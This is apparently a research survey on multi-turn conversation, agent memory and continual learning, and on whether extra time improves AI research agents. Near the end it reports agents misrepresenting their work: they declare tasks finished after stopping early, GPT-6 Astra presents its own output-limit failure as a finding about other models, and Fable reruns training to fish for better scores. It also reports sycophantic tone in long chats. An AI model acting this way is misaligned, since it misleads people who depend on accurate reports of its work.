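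### Newer models

The models in that experiment are now old. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards and found an average drop of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on programming tasks.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for eight models on 414 tasks of the same kind. Average accuracy fell from 92% with one message to 55% with several. That average includes some small, older models, but the table compares two recent ones with one of the best from 2025. Each cell gives the score with one message, then with several.

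| Task | GPT-4.1 (2025) | GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 97% → 73% | 96% → 93% | 97% → 88% |
| School maths | 92% → 71% | 95% → 77% | 95% → 65% |
| Database queries | 93% → 46% | 94% → 43% | 94% → 42% |
| Commands to other software | 95% → 63% | 87% → 41% | 95% → 51% |

The scores for 2025 and 2026 aren't fully comparable, because Chen and colleagues used a stricter method that counted only the model's last reply. Even so, the new models clearly do much better on programming, possibly because developers now train models heavily as coding agents.

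Five of the eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and the much smaller Gemma 4, scored 42% or 43% on the database tasks. When such different models get nearly the same result, something in the tasks or the scoring is probably limiting them all.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) raises another objection, that the original experiment revealed the pieces in random order, so a user might change a quantity before introducing it. This can't explain much of the drop, because Laban's team had discarded any task on which their checking model did much worse when given the pieces as a shuffled list. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) also found that the accuracy of GPT-5.5 and three other models kept falling as users revealed, revised and switched more of their requests.

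None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so they don't show how the strongest models of December 2026 would do. Evidence also suggests that the weakness comes from how developers train models and that training can reduce it. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used school maths problems given in pieces to train a model to keep a short running summary of what it had learned. The model improved on those problems and on harder maths that it had not trained on.

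### When a model's own replies help

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models benefit from what they wrote earlier in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took finished conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. This is close to the removal test for retention, applied within a conversation.

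Among 1,924 conversations that ended in a right or wrong answer, removing the models' earlier replies turned 303 failures into successes and 195 successes into failures, raising the success rate from 69% to 75%. But the effect depended on the task. Scores rose by 22 percentage points when the models had to give commands to other software, and fell by 13 points in programming, where the models were building on their own drafts.

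Some answers would have changed anyway, because a model doesn't always write the same reply twice. The team checked this with only one model, on 40 selected conversations, and found that removing the replies helped far more than trying again. They also limited every reply to 1,000 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

### Asking before answering

Someone told only that Jay is getting ready for a snowball fight would ask what he needs, but models seldom ask such questions. Laban and colleagues cite a study of conversation logs by Shaikh and others, which found that people are 15 times more likely than models to ask a follow-up question. In Laban and colleagues' own experiment, models usually attempted a full answer straight away on four of the six kinds of task.

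In programming and maths, where the timing of first answers varied enough to compare, models averaged 31% when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of a conversation and 64% when they waited until the final fifth. The models chose when to answer, so easier tasks may account for some of this difference. But the difference fits the snowball example, in which the early answer of three hours gets in the way of the right one.

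Models also need to ask questions because people often leave out information. In another study that Laban's team cite, researchers gave people a complete question to put to a model in a chat, and people passed on the whole question only 34% of the time.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions instead of a simulated user. GPT-5 scored 75 out of 100 on patients' opening questions but 59 by the second follow-up. Every other model's score also fell, although follow-up questions may be harder to answer.

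### Adapting and agreeing

A model that changes its answer whenever its partner speaks can appear to be adapting. Chen and colleagues used a design that can distinguish this from real adaptation. In one example, a customer wants four bags, which cost $300, then suggests buying two instead. The customer goes ahead with the change in one version of the conversation and decides against it in the other.

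| What the model does | Total if the customer accepts the change | Total if the customer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the suggestion | $300 | $300 |
| Goes along with anything the customer mentions | $150 | $150 |
| Follows the customer's decision | $150 | $300 |

Testing only accepted or only rejected suggestions would make one of the two bad habits look like adaptation. Across the eight models, accuracy was 55% without a suggestion, 50% when the user accepted one and 47% when the user rejected one. About 60% of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected suggestion. Two harmless clarifying questions alone lowered accuracy to 51%, so much of the drop came from the longer conversation itself.

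These errors look more like the models losing track of which requests still applied than like flattery, which would have led them to drop the suggestion as soon as the customer did. Losing track in this way would be a serious handicap in mathematics, where two people may consider and reject a dozen ideas in an afternoon. In a further test on four models, rejecting four suggestions in a row lowered accuracy by 21 points, compared with 8 points for four rounds of clarification.

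However, the customer in this design is always right about what they want. A mathematician can be wrong about a proof, so an experimenter would also have to raise false objections as confidently as correct ones.

Suppose one model changes its answer after 90% of the correct objections and 80% of the incorrect ones, while another does so after 70% and 10%. The first model's changes depend little on what the objection says, though it would seem the better partner to anyone who raised only correct objections. Experimenters should also include a challenge that gives no reason. Laban and others did this in 2023 by asking models "Are you sure?", and the models' performance dropped.

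A model can accept or reject a false lemma whether or not it flatters the user. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had 16 models continue real conversations and checked their replies for undesirable behaviour, such as a flattering tone. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 used that tone far more often in longer conversations than in their opening replies, and the newer Opus 5.5 did better.

### What mathematicians report

Accounts from mathematicians who use models every day are closer to what Tao had in mind, because nobody knows the answer in advance. But these accounts don't come from controlled experiments, and the mathematicians usually don't give a model half a problem.

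In March, Tao got little help from models on the hardest parts of his problems. Idrissi (2026), an associate professor at Université Paris Cité, is more positive in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*. He uses models to find references and counterexamples, suggest approaches and try to prove things, and they have helped him return to years of notes on ideas he had put off. But he writes that they "still need considerable supervision". When a model produces a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find the mistake, then reads the argument critically himself. He doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation, because models tend to make the same errors.

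In this routine, the models supply ideas and objections, and Idrissi decides which to pursue. He has seen little evidence of "sustained theory-building" or of an ability to choose which results to organise a paper around. He also describes how a model's argument can contain a single error, such as an extra assumption, among so much sensible mathematics that it takes an expert to find it. Help of this kind can easily take more time than it saves.

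The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates that AI makes them about 50% more productive at mathematics. It often does in minutes what used to take hours, but is still bad at other parts of the work, including coming up with theorems, writing and reorganising.

Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, is much more critical. In *Slow Maths*, she compares using AI in her profession to doping. Her colleagues began by having ChatGPT check a bibliography or proofread a calculation, and can now ask it to work out which calculation to do. Her account suggests that models are taking over some of the decisions that Idrissi still makes himself. She objects to what this does to mathematics, but doesn't say that the models make these decisions badly.

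None of these accounts or experiments establishes whether a mathematician and a model do better together than either would alone. Alpöge's work with Claude suggests that they can, but it is a single case. A proper test would give similar problems and the same amount of time to mathematicians, to a model and to pairs. In some of the pairs, the model should start a new session after every reply, with only a fresh prompt from its partner. If those pairs did as well as the others, the mathematician would be the one developing the idea.

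## Carrying lessons from one task to the next

In March, Patel asked Tao whether a model understands mathematics any better after solving a problem. Tao said no, and agreed that a model also learns nothing from trying and failing to solve one.

Developers can change this either by giving the model an external record of its earlier lessons or by updating its weights while people are using it. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean shared an external record, but everything in it was about a single proof. It is harder to learn something from one task that helps with a different one.

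### How an agent with memory works

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which an agent has to answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer. The tables have unhelpful names such as "g2_reviews", and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else.

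Suppose an early question is how many electronic products cost more than $50. An agent with memory might go through these steps:

1. It searches for prices above 50 and gets almost every product in the table. It looks at a few rows, finds a price of 12999 for a camera and realises that the unit is cents.
2. It writes down a lesson, that electronics prices are in cents.
3. The software around the model saves the lesson in a file or database.
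4. Ten questions later, when another question mentions prices, the software searches the saved lessons and puts this one into the model's context.
5. The model searches for prices above 5,000 straight away, which saves several queries.

Any of these steps can go wrong. If the agent writes that all prices are in cents, it will get the price of every book wrong. The search may not find the lesson, or the model may read it and ignore it. A correct lesson may also become false if somebody changes the database.

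Memory systems differ mainly in what they save and how they retrieve it. The simplest keeps the whole history in the context. Mem0 picks out facts automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, while Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) maintains a playbook that it updates after each problem. *ReasoningBank* (2025) describes a system that saves strategies drawn from both failures and successes. In the database example, a strategy might be to look at a few rows before filtering by a number. Unlike the lesson about cents, which helps with only one database, this strategy would help with any of them.

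ReasoningBank reports better performance and less repeated exploration. It also finds that memory and repeated attempts help each other. The system draws better lessons when it can compare successes and failures across several varied attempts at a task, and those lessons direct later attempts towards more promising approaches. If this holds up elsewhere, it is a small-scale exception to Tao's picture of machines that jump and fail without learning from the attempt.

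Many older tests of memory only checked whether a chatbot could recall personal details about its user. *MemGym* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) argues that systems developed for such tests do poorly at coding and web browsing, where an agent has to form memories as it works. Its own test scores memory separately from reasoning, retrieval and tool use, because otherwise a strong model with a bad memory can outscore a weak model with a good one.

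### Updating the weights, and why models forget

If training could put the lesson about cents into the weights, the agent wouldn't need to find a note. Training might also capture things that are hard to put into words. One method, test-time training, adjusts the weights, or a smaller adaptive memory, based on the material a model processes during use.

The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training badly damages old skills. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), researchers had described the underlying problem by 1989. It arises because different skills share the same weights.

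A model with two weights, *u* and *v*, can show this. It multiplies its first input by *u* and its second by *v*, then adds the results. Its first task is to answer 2 when the inputs are 1 and 1, which it does with *u* = 1 and *v* = 1. Its second task is to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Training on the second task alone raises *u* to 3 and leaves *v* at 1, because *v* makes no difference when its input is 0. The model now answers 4 on the first task. Setting *u* to 3 and *v* to −1 would have solved both tasks, but the new training did not push *v* toward −1.

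Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, would lead the model to the solution that works for both tasks. But the developer has to keep suitable old examples, and a large language model has a vast number of skills to protect. Developers can also penalise changes to weights that matter for old tasks. In the example, penalising changes to *u* would protect the first task but make the second harder to learn. Another option is to freeze the original weights and train a small number of extra ones.

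Written notes avoid this problem because saving a new note doesn't overwrite the others, but the model won't necessarily do better with them.

### The same system with and without its history

Asawa and colleagues ran each system on the same problems in two ways, once with whatever it had kept from earlier problems and once with a fresh start on every problem. This is the removal test for retention. They call the difference in score the gain, and to compare tasks they express it as a share of the possible improvement:

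gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Suppose an agent uses 12 of its 15 database queries per question when it starts fresh and 6 when it has its history. It saves 20% of its budget without the history and 60% with it. If the maximum saving is 100%, the history adds 40 percentage points out of a possible 80, so the gain is 50%.

Besides the database, the tasks involved working in a codebase, monitoring radio channels, forecasting sales, studying disease outbreaks and playing poker. All twelve systems had a positive average gain, but even the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, gained only 25% of the possible improvement.

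Five systems used the same model, GPT-5.4, with different kinds of memory.

| What the system kept | Gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Facts picked out by Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| The whole history | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| One long conversation in Codex, condensed as it grew | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE's playbook | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| A notepad that the model updated at each turn | 7.8% | $14.30 |

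Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. This is true of ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 gained as much as the full history did, with a lower total score. The margins of error for both Mem0 and the full history are wide. The playbook is the most striking failure, since it cost over three times as much as keeping the full history and helped less than half as much.

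An agent can keep its full history only while that history fits in the context. These tasks had at most 90 problems each, and an agent that worked for months would have to condense or discard some of it. Both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained less from relying on their own notes than from seeing the full history.

The systems also improved much more on some tasks than on others. The best system made clear progress at forecasting sales and monitoring radio channels. In the radio task, transmitters fall silent for long periods, and an agent without its history leaves them out of its report because they don't appear in the current scan. Remembering a silent transmitter is useful, but it is very different from getting better at signal processing. In poker, coding and the disease studies, the best system did about equally well with and without its history. Experts had confirmed that the disease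 studies contained patterns an agent could learn, but no system found them, apparently because the systems were misled by chance correlations.

Halfway through the database task, the testers renamed tables and reformatted columns, which made some of the old lessons false. Agents often kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. The team also measured how much a system's history helped on the first problem after a change like this, before it had any feedback on the new version. It hardly helped ACE, or GPT-5.4 with its whole history. Nearly all of their improvement came from working on the same version of a task repeatedly.

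An external record can therefore improve later sessions, but much of the benefit disappears when a new problem differs enough from the old ones. The models came out between December 2025 and April 2026, and newer ones may do better. The comparison also doesn't equalize computing, because a system that rereads a long history uses more than one that starts fresh.

### When a lesson spreads too far

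A correct lesson can also do harm if the agent applies it to the wrong task. An agent that has repaired several programs by converting all times to a single time zone might break a program that is supposed to show local time. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, using twelve rounds of code repair in which the same few types of task kept returning.

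One agent tests each proposed lesson by running code before saving it. It files the lesson under the type of task it came from and retrieves it only for tasks of that type. Over 27 sequences in random order, its average score was 0.063 higher than that of an agent that used all its lessons for every task, and 0.055 higher than that of an agent that saved nothing. Using every lesson for every task was therefore slightly worse than having no memory. Both differences are modest, and the filing system depends on someone having sorted the tasks into types. In mathematics, the most valuable lessons are often those that carry over from one type of problem to another, as when Alpöge applied a method for counting solutions on curves to the ordinary primes.

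The *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October, has tasks closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 of them, each with five levels. In one, an engineer maintains an old design for a computer processor. On the first level, the agent lists which later bug fixes affect the company's chips. On the second, it uses that list to explain why a counter gives wrong readings, and on the third it adapts the fixes to the old design and reruns its earlier tests. By the fifth, it has to write a notice for customers about chips already sold. To pass a level and go on to the next, an agent's work must meet every item on a checklist, which has about 27 items on average.

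The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42% of the 600 levels with one try at each. When it got feedback and a second try after a failure, it passed 48%, at a cost of $721. The table shows how far it got with the second try.

| Level | Tasks that reached it | Tasks that passed it | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 86% |
| 2 | 103 | 68 | 66% |
| 3 | 68 | 47 | 69% |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 85% |
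| 5 | 40 | 28 | 70% |

The agent completed only 28 of 120 tasks, but most of the decline comes from the rule that one failure ends the task, so the low total is weak evidence that it failed to build on earlier work. Among tasks that reached each level, the pass rate on levels 3 to 5 stayed above the 66% of level 2, even though the checklists got longer. The agent may have been learning as it went, but it is equally possible that the tasks that reached level 4 suited it from the start, just as the Erdős problems left after several sweeps are the hardest ones.

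The exam's designers describe a comparison in which the agent loses its memory between tasks, but they haven't run it. It would help show whether agents carry lessons from one task to the next. The effect of feedback is also unclear, because the agents that received it also got another try. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 27% to 40%, but it would probably have improved somewhat on a second try without feedback. Results also depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model. With a second try, six models averaged 28% in Hermes-Agent and 17% in OpenClaw, but the two harnesses differ in more than how they handle memory.

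### Do models use the lemmas they save?

When a memory system raises a model's score, the saved material may not be the reason. Researchers encountered this problem with library learning, in which a system saves lemmas, functions or other tools as it solves problems and retrieves them for later ones. The idea is attractive for mathematics because a growing library of lemmas is what someone climbing Tao's wall would want.

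*Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) found that two such systems, LEGO-Prover and TroVE, did not directly reuse the tools they had learned. A system might also benefit indirectly, for example by adapting an old lemma instead of citing it, but the tests suggested that this couldn't fully explain the higher scores either.

The developers of both systems had relied heavily on accuracy and had run ablations, experiments that remove part of a system to see what it contributes. *Library Learning Doesn't* calls their claims sensible but their ablations too aggressive. An invented example shows how such a test can mislead. Say a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and so a 65% chance over ten attempts. A library system also makes extra calls to the model to write and improve lemmas, and these calls occasionally happen to produce a solution. If they are worth five more attempts,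 the chance rises to 79%, even if the system never reuses a lemma. A tester who removes all the lemma writing will see the score drop back to 65% and may conclude that the library was responsible for the difference.

A fairer ablation would keep the extra calls and only hide the saved lemmas from the system. A tester can also check the finished proofs for lemmas from the library. After a closer study of LEGO-Prover, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, called for researchers to analyse what a system actually does with its library and to compare it with systems given an equal computing budget.

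Cheng and colleagues later ran a test much like the fairer ablation. They changed only which lessons the agent retrieved, and kept the proposed lessons, the decisions about which to save and the completed tasks the same. The average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816 when the agent retrieved lessons only from the same type of task. Extra attempts can't explain that difference, so in this case the content of the saved lessons clearly affected the result, whether they helped or hurt.

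*Library Learning Doesn't* ended by asking whether language models can learn tools and reuse them word for word. The Fermat proof shows that they can do this with lemmas within one project, since it used nearly all the theorems its agents had posted. But those agents had a published proof to follow, while LEGO-Prover had to predict which lemmas would be useful for problems it hadn't seen, which is much harder. The 2024 findings therefore no longer describe what models can do, but the warning about scores still applies to any new memory system.

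### The argument over learning on the job

Patel (2025) argued in a June essay that the lack of continual learning is a "huge huge problem" and the main reason companies can't use models as employees. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to help with his podcast, and rated them five out of ten at jobs such as tidying up transcripts. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, but with a model he could only rewrite the prompt.

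He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student play until her first mistake, then sending her away and writing instructions for the next student, who has never played. Nobody learns to play that way, however good the instructions become. The comparison works best for skills that people can't put into words. It fits mathematics less well, because mathematicians can write down most of what they know, though perhaps not their sense of which approach is worth a month's work.

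Patel did notice that models learn within a session. When he threw out a model's paragraph and showed it his own version, its next suggestions were better, but this didn't last into the next session. Condensed notes didn't solve the problem for him. Claude Code often undid an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. Asawa's results with notepads fit that experience.

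He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He expected enormous effects, because copies of a model doing different jobs could pool everything they learned.

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has a more basic objection. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he said that language models learn what a person would say, while an intelligent agent has to act, see what happens and learn from that. Patel suggested that developers could start with a language model and add this kind of learning. Sutton replied that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get locked into it, and methods that learn from experience eventually overtake theirs.

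By 2026 Sutton had co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. When an interviewer in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* pointed out that assistants already remember things about their users, Sutton answered, "Their weights never change". He considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", though he was talking to an investment firm and mentioned that they had discussed investing that day. He now credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence, whereas Patel described him as believing they are a dead end.

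It seems too strict to say that learning requires a change in the weights, because then none of the systems that Asawa's team tested learned anything, even those that did clearly worse once they lost their history. But Sutton's objection is still serious if a model can acquire some things only through training, such as a fluent command of a new theory.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that anything so different is needed. He told Patel in February 2026 that training already gives models broader knowledge than any person has, and that they also learn from whatever is in their context, which he described as a weaker, shorter-term version of learning on the job. He thought the two together "may just be enough" for AI at the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center".

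Amodei argued that a million tokens in context can be worth days of human learning. At Anthropic, he said, engineers rarely complained that Claude hadn't worked at the company for a year. Patel objected that programming is a special case, because the code acts as an external memory. Amodei took this as support for his view, because if a model can read the code and find everything that a new employee would take six months to learn, it has learned that material from its context.

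They were partly arguing about how much of a job is written down. For Patel's video editor, Amodei imagined a model that reads the history of edits, looks up how viewers reacted and asks the staff questions. The model would still need a context long enough to hold all this. If a million tokens is worth a week of human learning, six months would take about 26 million. Patel said that models seem to get worse at using very long contexts. Amodei attributed this to companies training models on shorter contexts than they later offer, and called it an engineering problem.

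Amodei's emphasis has shifted. In August 2025 he said that continual learning was probably "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. By February he was arguing that AI companies could get most of the way without it, though he still saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two. His colleague Sholto Douglas had predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In October, the *Continual Learning Exam* still tested Claude and its competitors with fixed weights.

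Others place the difficulty in between. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, called the difficulty Patel describes "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". It expected better ways of organising a model's context in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that models already have two superhuman memories, in their weights and their context, but no way to move knowledge from one to the other. It suggests that a method for this may be closer than most people assume. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interviewer asked the founders of Engram, a startup, to explain why their website describes its models as "always training".

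The researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Patel's June essay that people on the job may learn much as models do in reinforcement learning, by noticing what went well and adjusting. In his view, models are worse at this because they can't judge their own work as reliably and they learn less from each example. He thought both were improving, and that ordinary fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, would probably be enough for Patel's podcast tasks. In another reply, one of the writers of the forecast *AI 2027* gave even odds of humanlike learning by the end of 2028, and expected companies to get there gradually by retraining models on what they had done at work, first every week and then every day.

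Patel also came to expect gradual progress. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he added that the companies' behaviour counts against a quick solution. They were paying other firms to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or Excel, and he thought this would be pointless if they were close to a model that could learn on the job. But a company might pay for both these environments and work on learning on the job, since it can sell a model that uses Excel today.

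The experiments so far partly support both sides. Models did best when they could see their whole history, as Amodei would expect, but they still missed at least three quarters of the possible improvement. The experiments don't show whether training would work better, because Asawa and colleagues tested no system that updates its weights. To find out, researchers would have to give one copy of a model some experience as text in its context, train another copy on the same experience, and test both on new, related problems.

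## Whether more time produces better research

A researcher can test whether an agent builds on its own work by giving it more time on a single task. The results should keep improving if the agent uses its earlier work, and level off if it only makes repeated attempts.

The two cases can look alike in practice because testers usually keep an agent's best result. Suppose an agent that learns nothing makes a fresh attempt every two hours, and its scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

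| Total time | Attempts | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 | 50.0 |
| 4 hours | 2 | 55.6 |
| 6 hours | 3 | 58.5 |
| 12 hours | 6 | 62.7 |
| 32 hours | 16 | 67.7 |

The best score keeps rising, but more and more slowly. An agent that builds on its earlier work may slow down similarly, because a program can only run so fast and a model can only get so accurate. The shape of the curve is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent builds on its work, and a tester needs to compare one long run with several short ones that use the same total budget.

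In RE-Bench (2024), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, gave agents and human experts the same AI research tasks, with budgets measured in hours. The agents were ahead at two hours but fell behind over longer periods. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent could spend its budget on one long attempt or on several short ones, with only the best counting, and that the ideal number of attempts differed from agent to agent. The agents fell behind despite the advantage of repeated attempts, which was good evidence at the time that people made better use of extra hours, though those agents are now two years old.

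### Agents that stop early

Zheng and colleagues studied newer agents on two benchmarks that score work in progress. AutoLab has 36 research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics processors, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. FrontierSWE has 34 software tasks with a time limit of 20 hours.

In two thirds of the 665 AutoLab runs, the agent stopped early, typically after about a third of the available time. It nearly always announced that it had finished, but its last submission was a new best in only 26% of these cases. Agents checked the clock in only a tenth of all runs. Other runs by the same model that had a similar score and kept going gained about 5 more points on AutoLab and 7 on FrontierSWE by the deadline.

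Average scores can level off partly because many agents have stopped working. On AutoLab, the average rate of improvement fell by a factor of almost nine between an early part of the budget and a late one. The share of runs still going fell from 81% to 44%, a factor of 1.8, and progress within those runs slowed by a factor of about 4.8. These two factors multiply to give the total decline, and stopped runs account for 28% of it on a logarithmic scale.

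The ranking of models also depends on whether their gains are measured against the time allowed or the time used. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically used only a fifth of their time. Of the seven models, they gained the least for the time allowed but the most per hour worked. Early hours are the most productive, so measuring gains per hour worked favors models that stop early. But the two still came first and third when Zheng and colleagues compared the same early period for every model.

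Zheng and colleagues used the same recordings to make something close to a matched-budget comparison. They took runs a tenth of the way through the budget and compared continuing them with giving the same time to a fresh run, keeping the better score in each case. Continuing scored 5.8 points higher on AutoLab and 5.1 points higher on FrontierSWE. On AutoLab, it scored higher even when the run hadn't improved for 30% of the budget.

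This is evidence of reuse, but the agents may simply have reused their code. A fresh agent has to write a working program before it can improve one. Working code is useful partial progress, but an agent can build on it without having learned anything from earlier failures. To isolate the effect of those lessons, a tester would have to give a fresh agent the code without the history.

Repeated attempts also helped, but only because the benchmark was used to pick the best one. Starting a new run whenever an agent quit, and keeping the best result, added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. When the harness submitted the last attempt instead, the same restarts lowered the score by about 8 points compared with a single run.

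### Longer runs

EdgeBench, a third benchmark in the same analysis, doesn't let agents stop. Of the improvement each of its five models made between hour 2 and hour 12, 31% to 43% came after hour 6. This late improvement doesn't necessarily mean the models were learning, because the agent in the invented example never learns anything and still makes 33% of its improvement in those last six hours.

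A completely flat curve is more informative, because even independent attempts should occasionally produce a new best. *AREX-2* (2026) reports on an agent that gets a score after each submission and uses it to decide what to change. Across 188 programming problems, its average best score rose from 54.4 after one hour to 65.9 after two and 70.7 after five. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 44.7 after two hours and stayed there. It may have stopped working on the problems, or made attempts too similar to be likely to produce a new best by chance. AREX-2 ran with a harness its developers had optimised for it, so the contrast doesn't show that the model itself is better at building on its work.

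*AutoDataBench* (2026) gives one reason more time can help. Its agents write tasks of a suitable difficulty for another model. An agent built on Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes per task and 0.541 with 180 minutes. With more time, it could run the other model on a draft, see how often it succeeded and adjust the difficulty, which it couldn't have done by reasoning alone. This is adaptation, but a comparison with the best of four separate 45-minute runs would have helped show how much it contributed to the higher score.

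### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In much research, drafts aren't scored, so an agent has to judge its own progress. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks of this kind from its own work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

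The score is the share of checklist items that the work satisfies, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) caution in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the models are two thirds of the way to automation, because they may have satisfied the easier items.

In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set the limit on their output too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. On a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but produced a cluttered graph.

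Epoch repeated the study in November with newer models and again graded the work by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

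The models failed across the board partly because of which tasks are in the test. A test that drops tasks models have mastered will always make them look unready. Before the October results, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and staff now partly automate that step.

Hong found that, on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

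### Three possible causes

These faults don't necessarily mean that the models can't accumulate understanding. An agent that keeps its first attempt hasn't built much on it, but it might have improved the draft a great deal if it had recognised the flaws or if the harness had made it continue.

Reusing existing ideas is poor evidence for any of the causes, because an agent can build steadily on a known technique, as most researchers do. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied seven models on 36 long research tasks and found that the best solutions mostly adapted or combined established techniques. New methods were rare.

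Another Epoch test distinguished having an idea from making it work. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method, then compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Fable's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, after adjusting for its slow training, and seems to have come from earlier methods (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

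Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would raise their best score. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". These reruns used part of a large research budget, and repeated attempts like them make time budgets hard to interpret.

Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training also fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several negative experiments. It responded to its results but drew the wrong conclusion, since the method works.

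Poor judgement explains this better than a lack of memory, and it also fits Epoch's study of its own work. Astra had all the information it needed to detect that its output limit was too low. A model that rates its own draft above a better one is also unlikely to revise it, and if it writes several drafts, it may submit the wrong one. The restarts on AutoLab showed how much this can hurt results.

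The agents' setup also matters. If the harness lets an agent stop early, the rest of the budget goes unused, and some models stop at odd moments. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an agent that declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. In another run, an agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours but never changed its approach again, although it had 110 hours left. The paper suggests that agents have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learn from human data.

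A harness can also make an agent lose track of its work. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents typically stopped improving after about nine hours and spent much of their remaining effort on retries, debugging and similar experiments. The paper connects this with the growing amount of material in the agents' context. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) describes AiScientist, a system whose agents keep a shared record in files. It started more slowly than two other systems but kept improving after they levelled off. When the researchers removed the files, its score for replicating published papers fell by 6.4 points. At least some of the levelling off therefore comes from how agents store their work, and better software can reduce it.

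### An experiment to separate them

A tester could give one model eight hours on each of Epoch's tasks and require it to use all the time. In half of the trials, the model would work in four two-hour sessions, starting fresh each time. In the other half, it would work continuously and save a draft every two hours. The model and an expert would then separately choose which of the four drafts to submit. Graders would score both choices without knowing who had made them.

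The results might look like this, with invented scores:

| | Model chooses | Expert chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Four fresh sessions | 66% | 72% |
| One continuous run | 67% | 85% |

If an ordinary run that could stop at any time scored 65%, preventing early stops would have added very little. The 13-point difference between the expert's choices would show that the model produced better work by continuing than by starting again. But the model would have submitted a draft much worse than its best, so its main problem would be judging its drafts. If the expert's choices scored 72% in both rows, the continuous run would have been no better than separate attempts, as Tao's picture predicts.

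Judgement includes deciding which direction to pursue during a run, as well as choosing between finished drafts. In a further set of continuous runs, the expert could tell the model every two hours which draft was best, without giving reasons. A large improvement would mean the model can build on good work once somebody points it out. Alpöge did something similar when he chose among Claude's suggestions for the Riemann proof.

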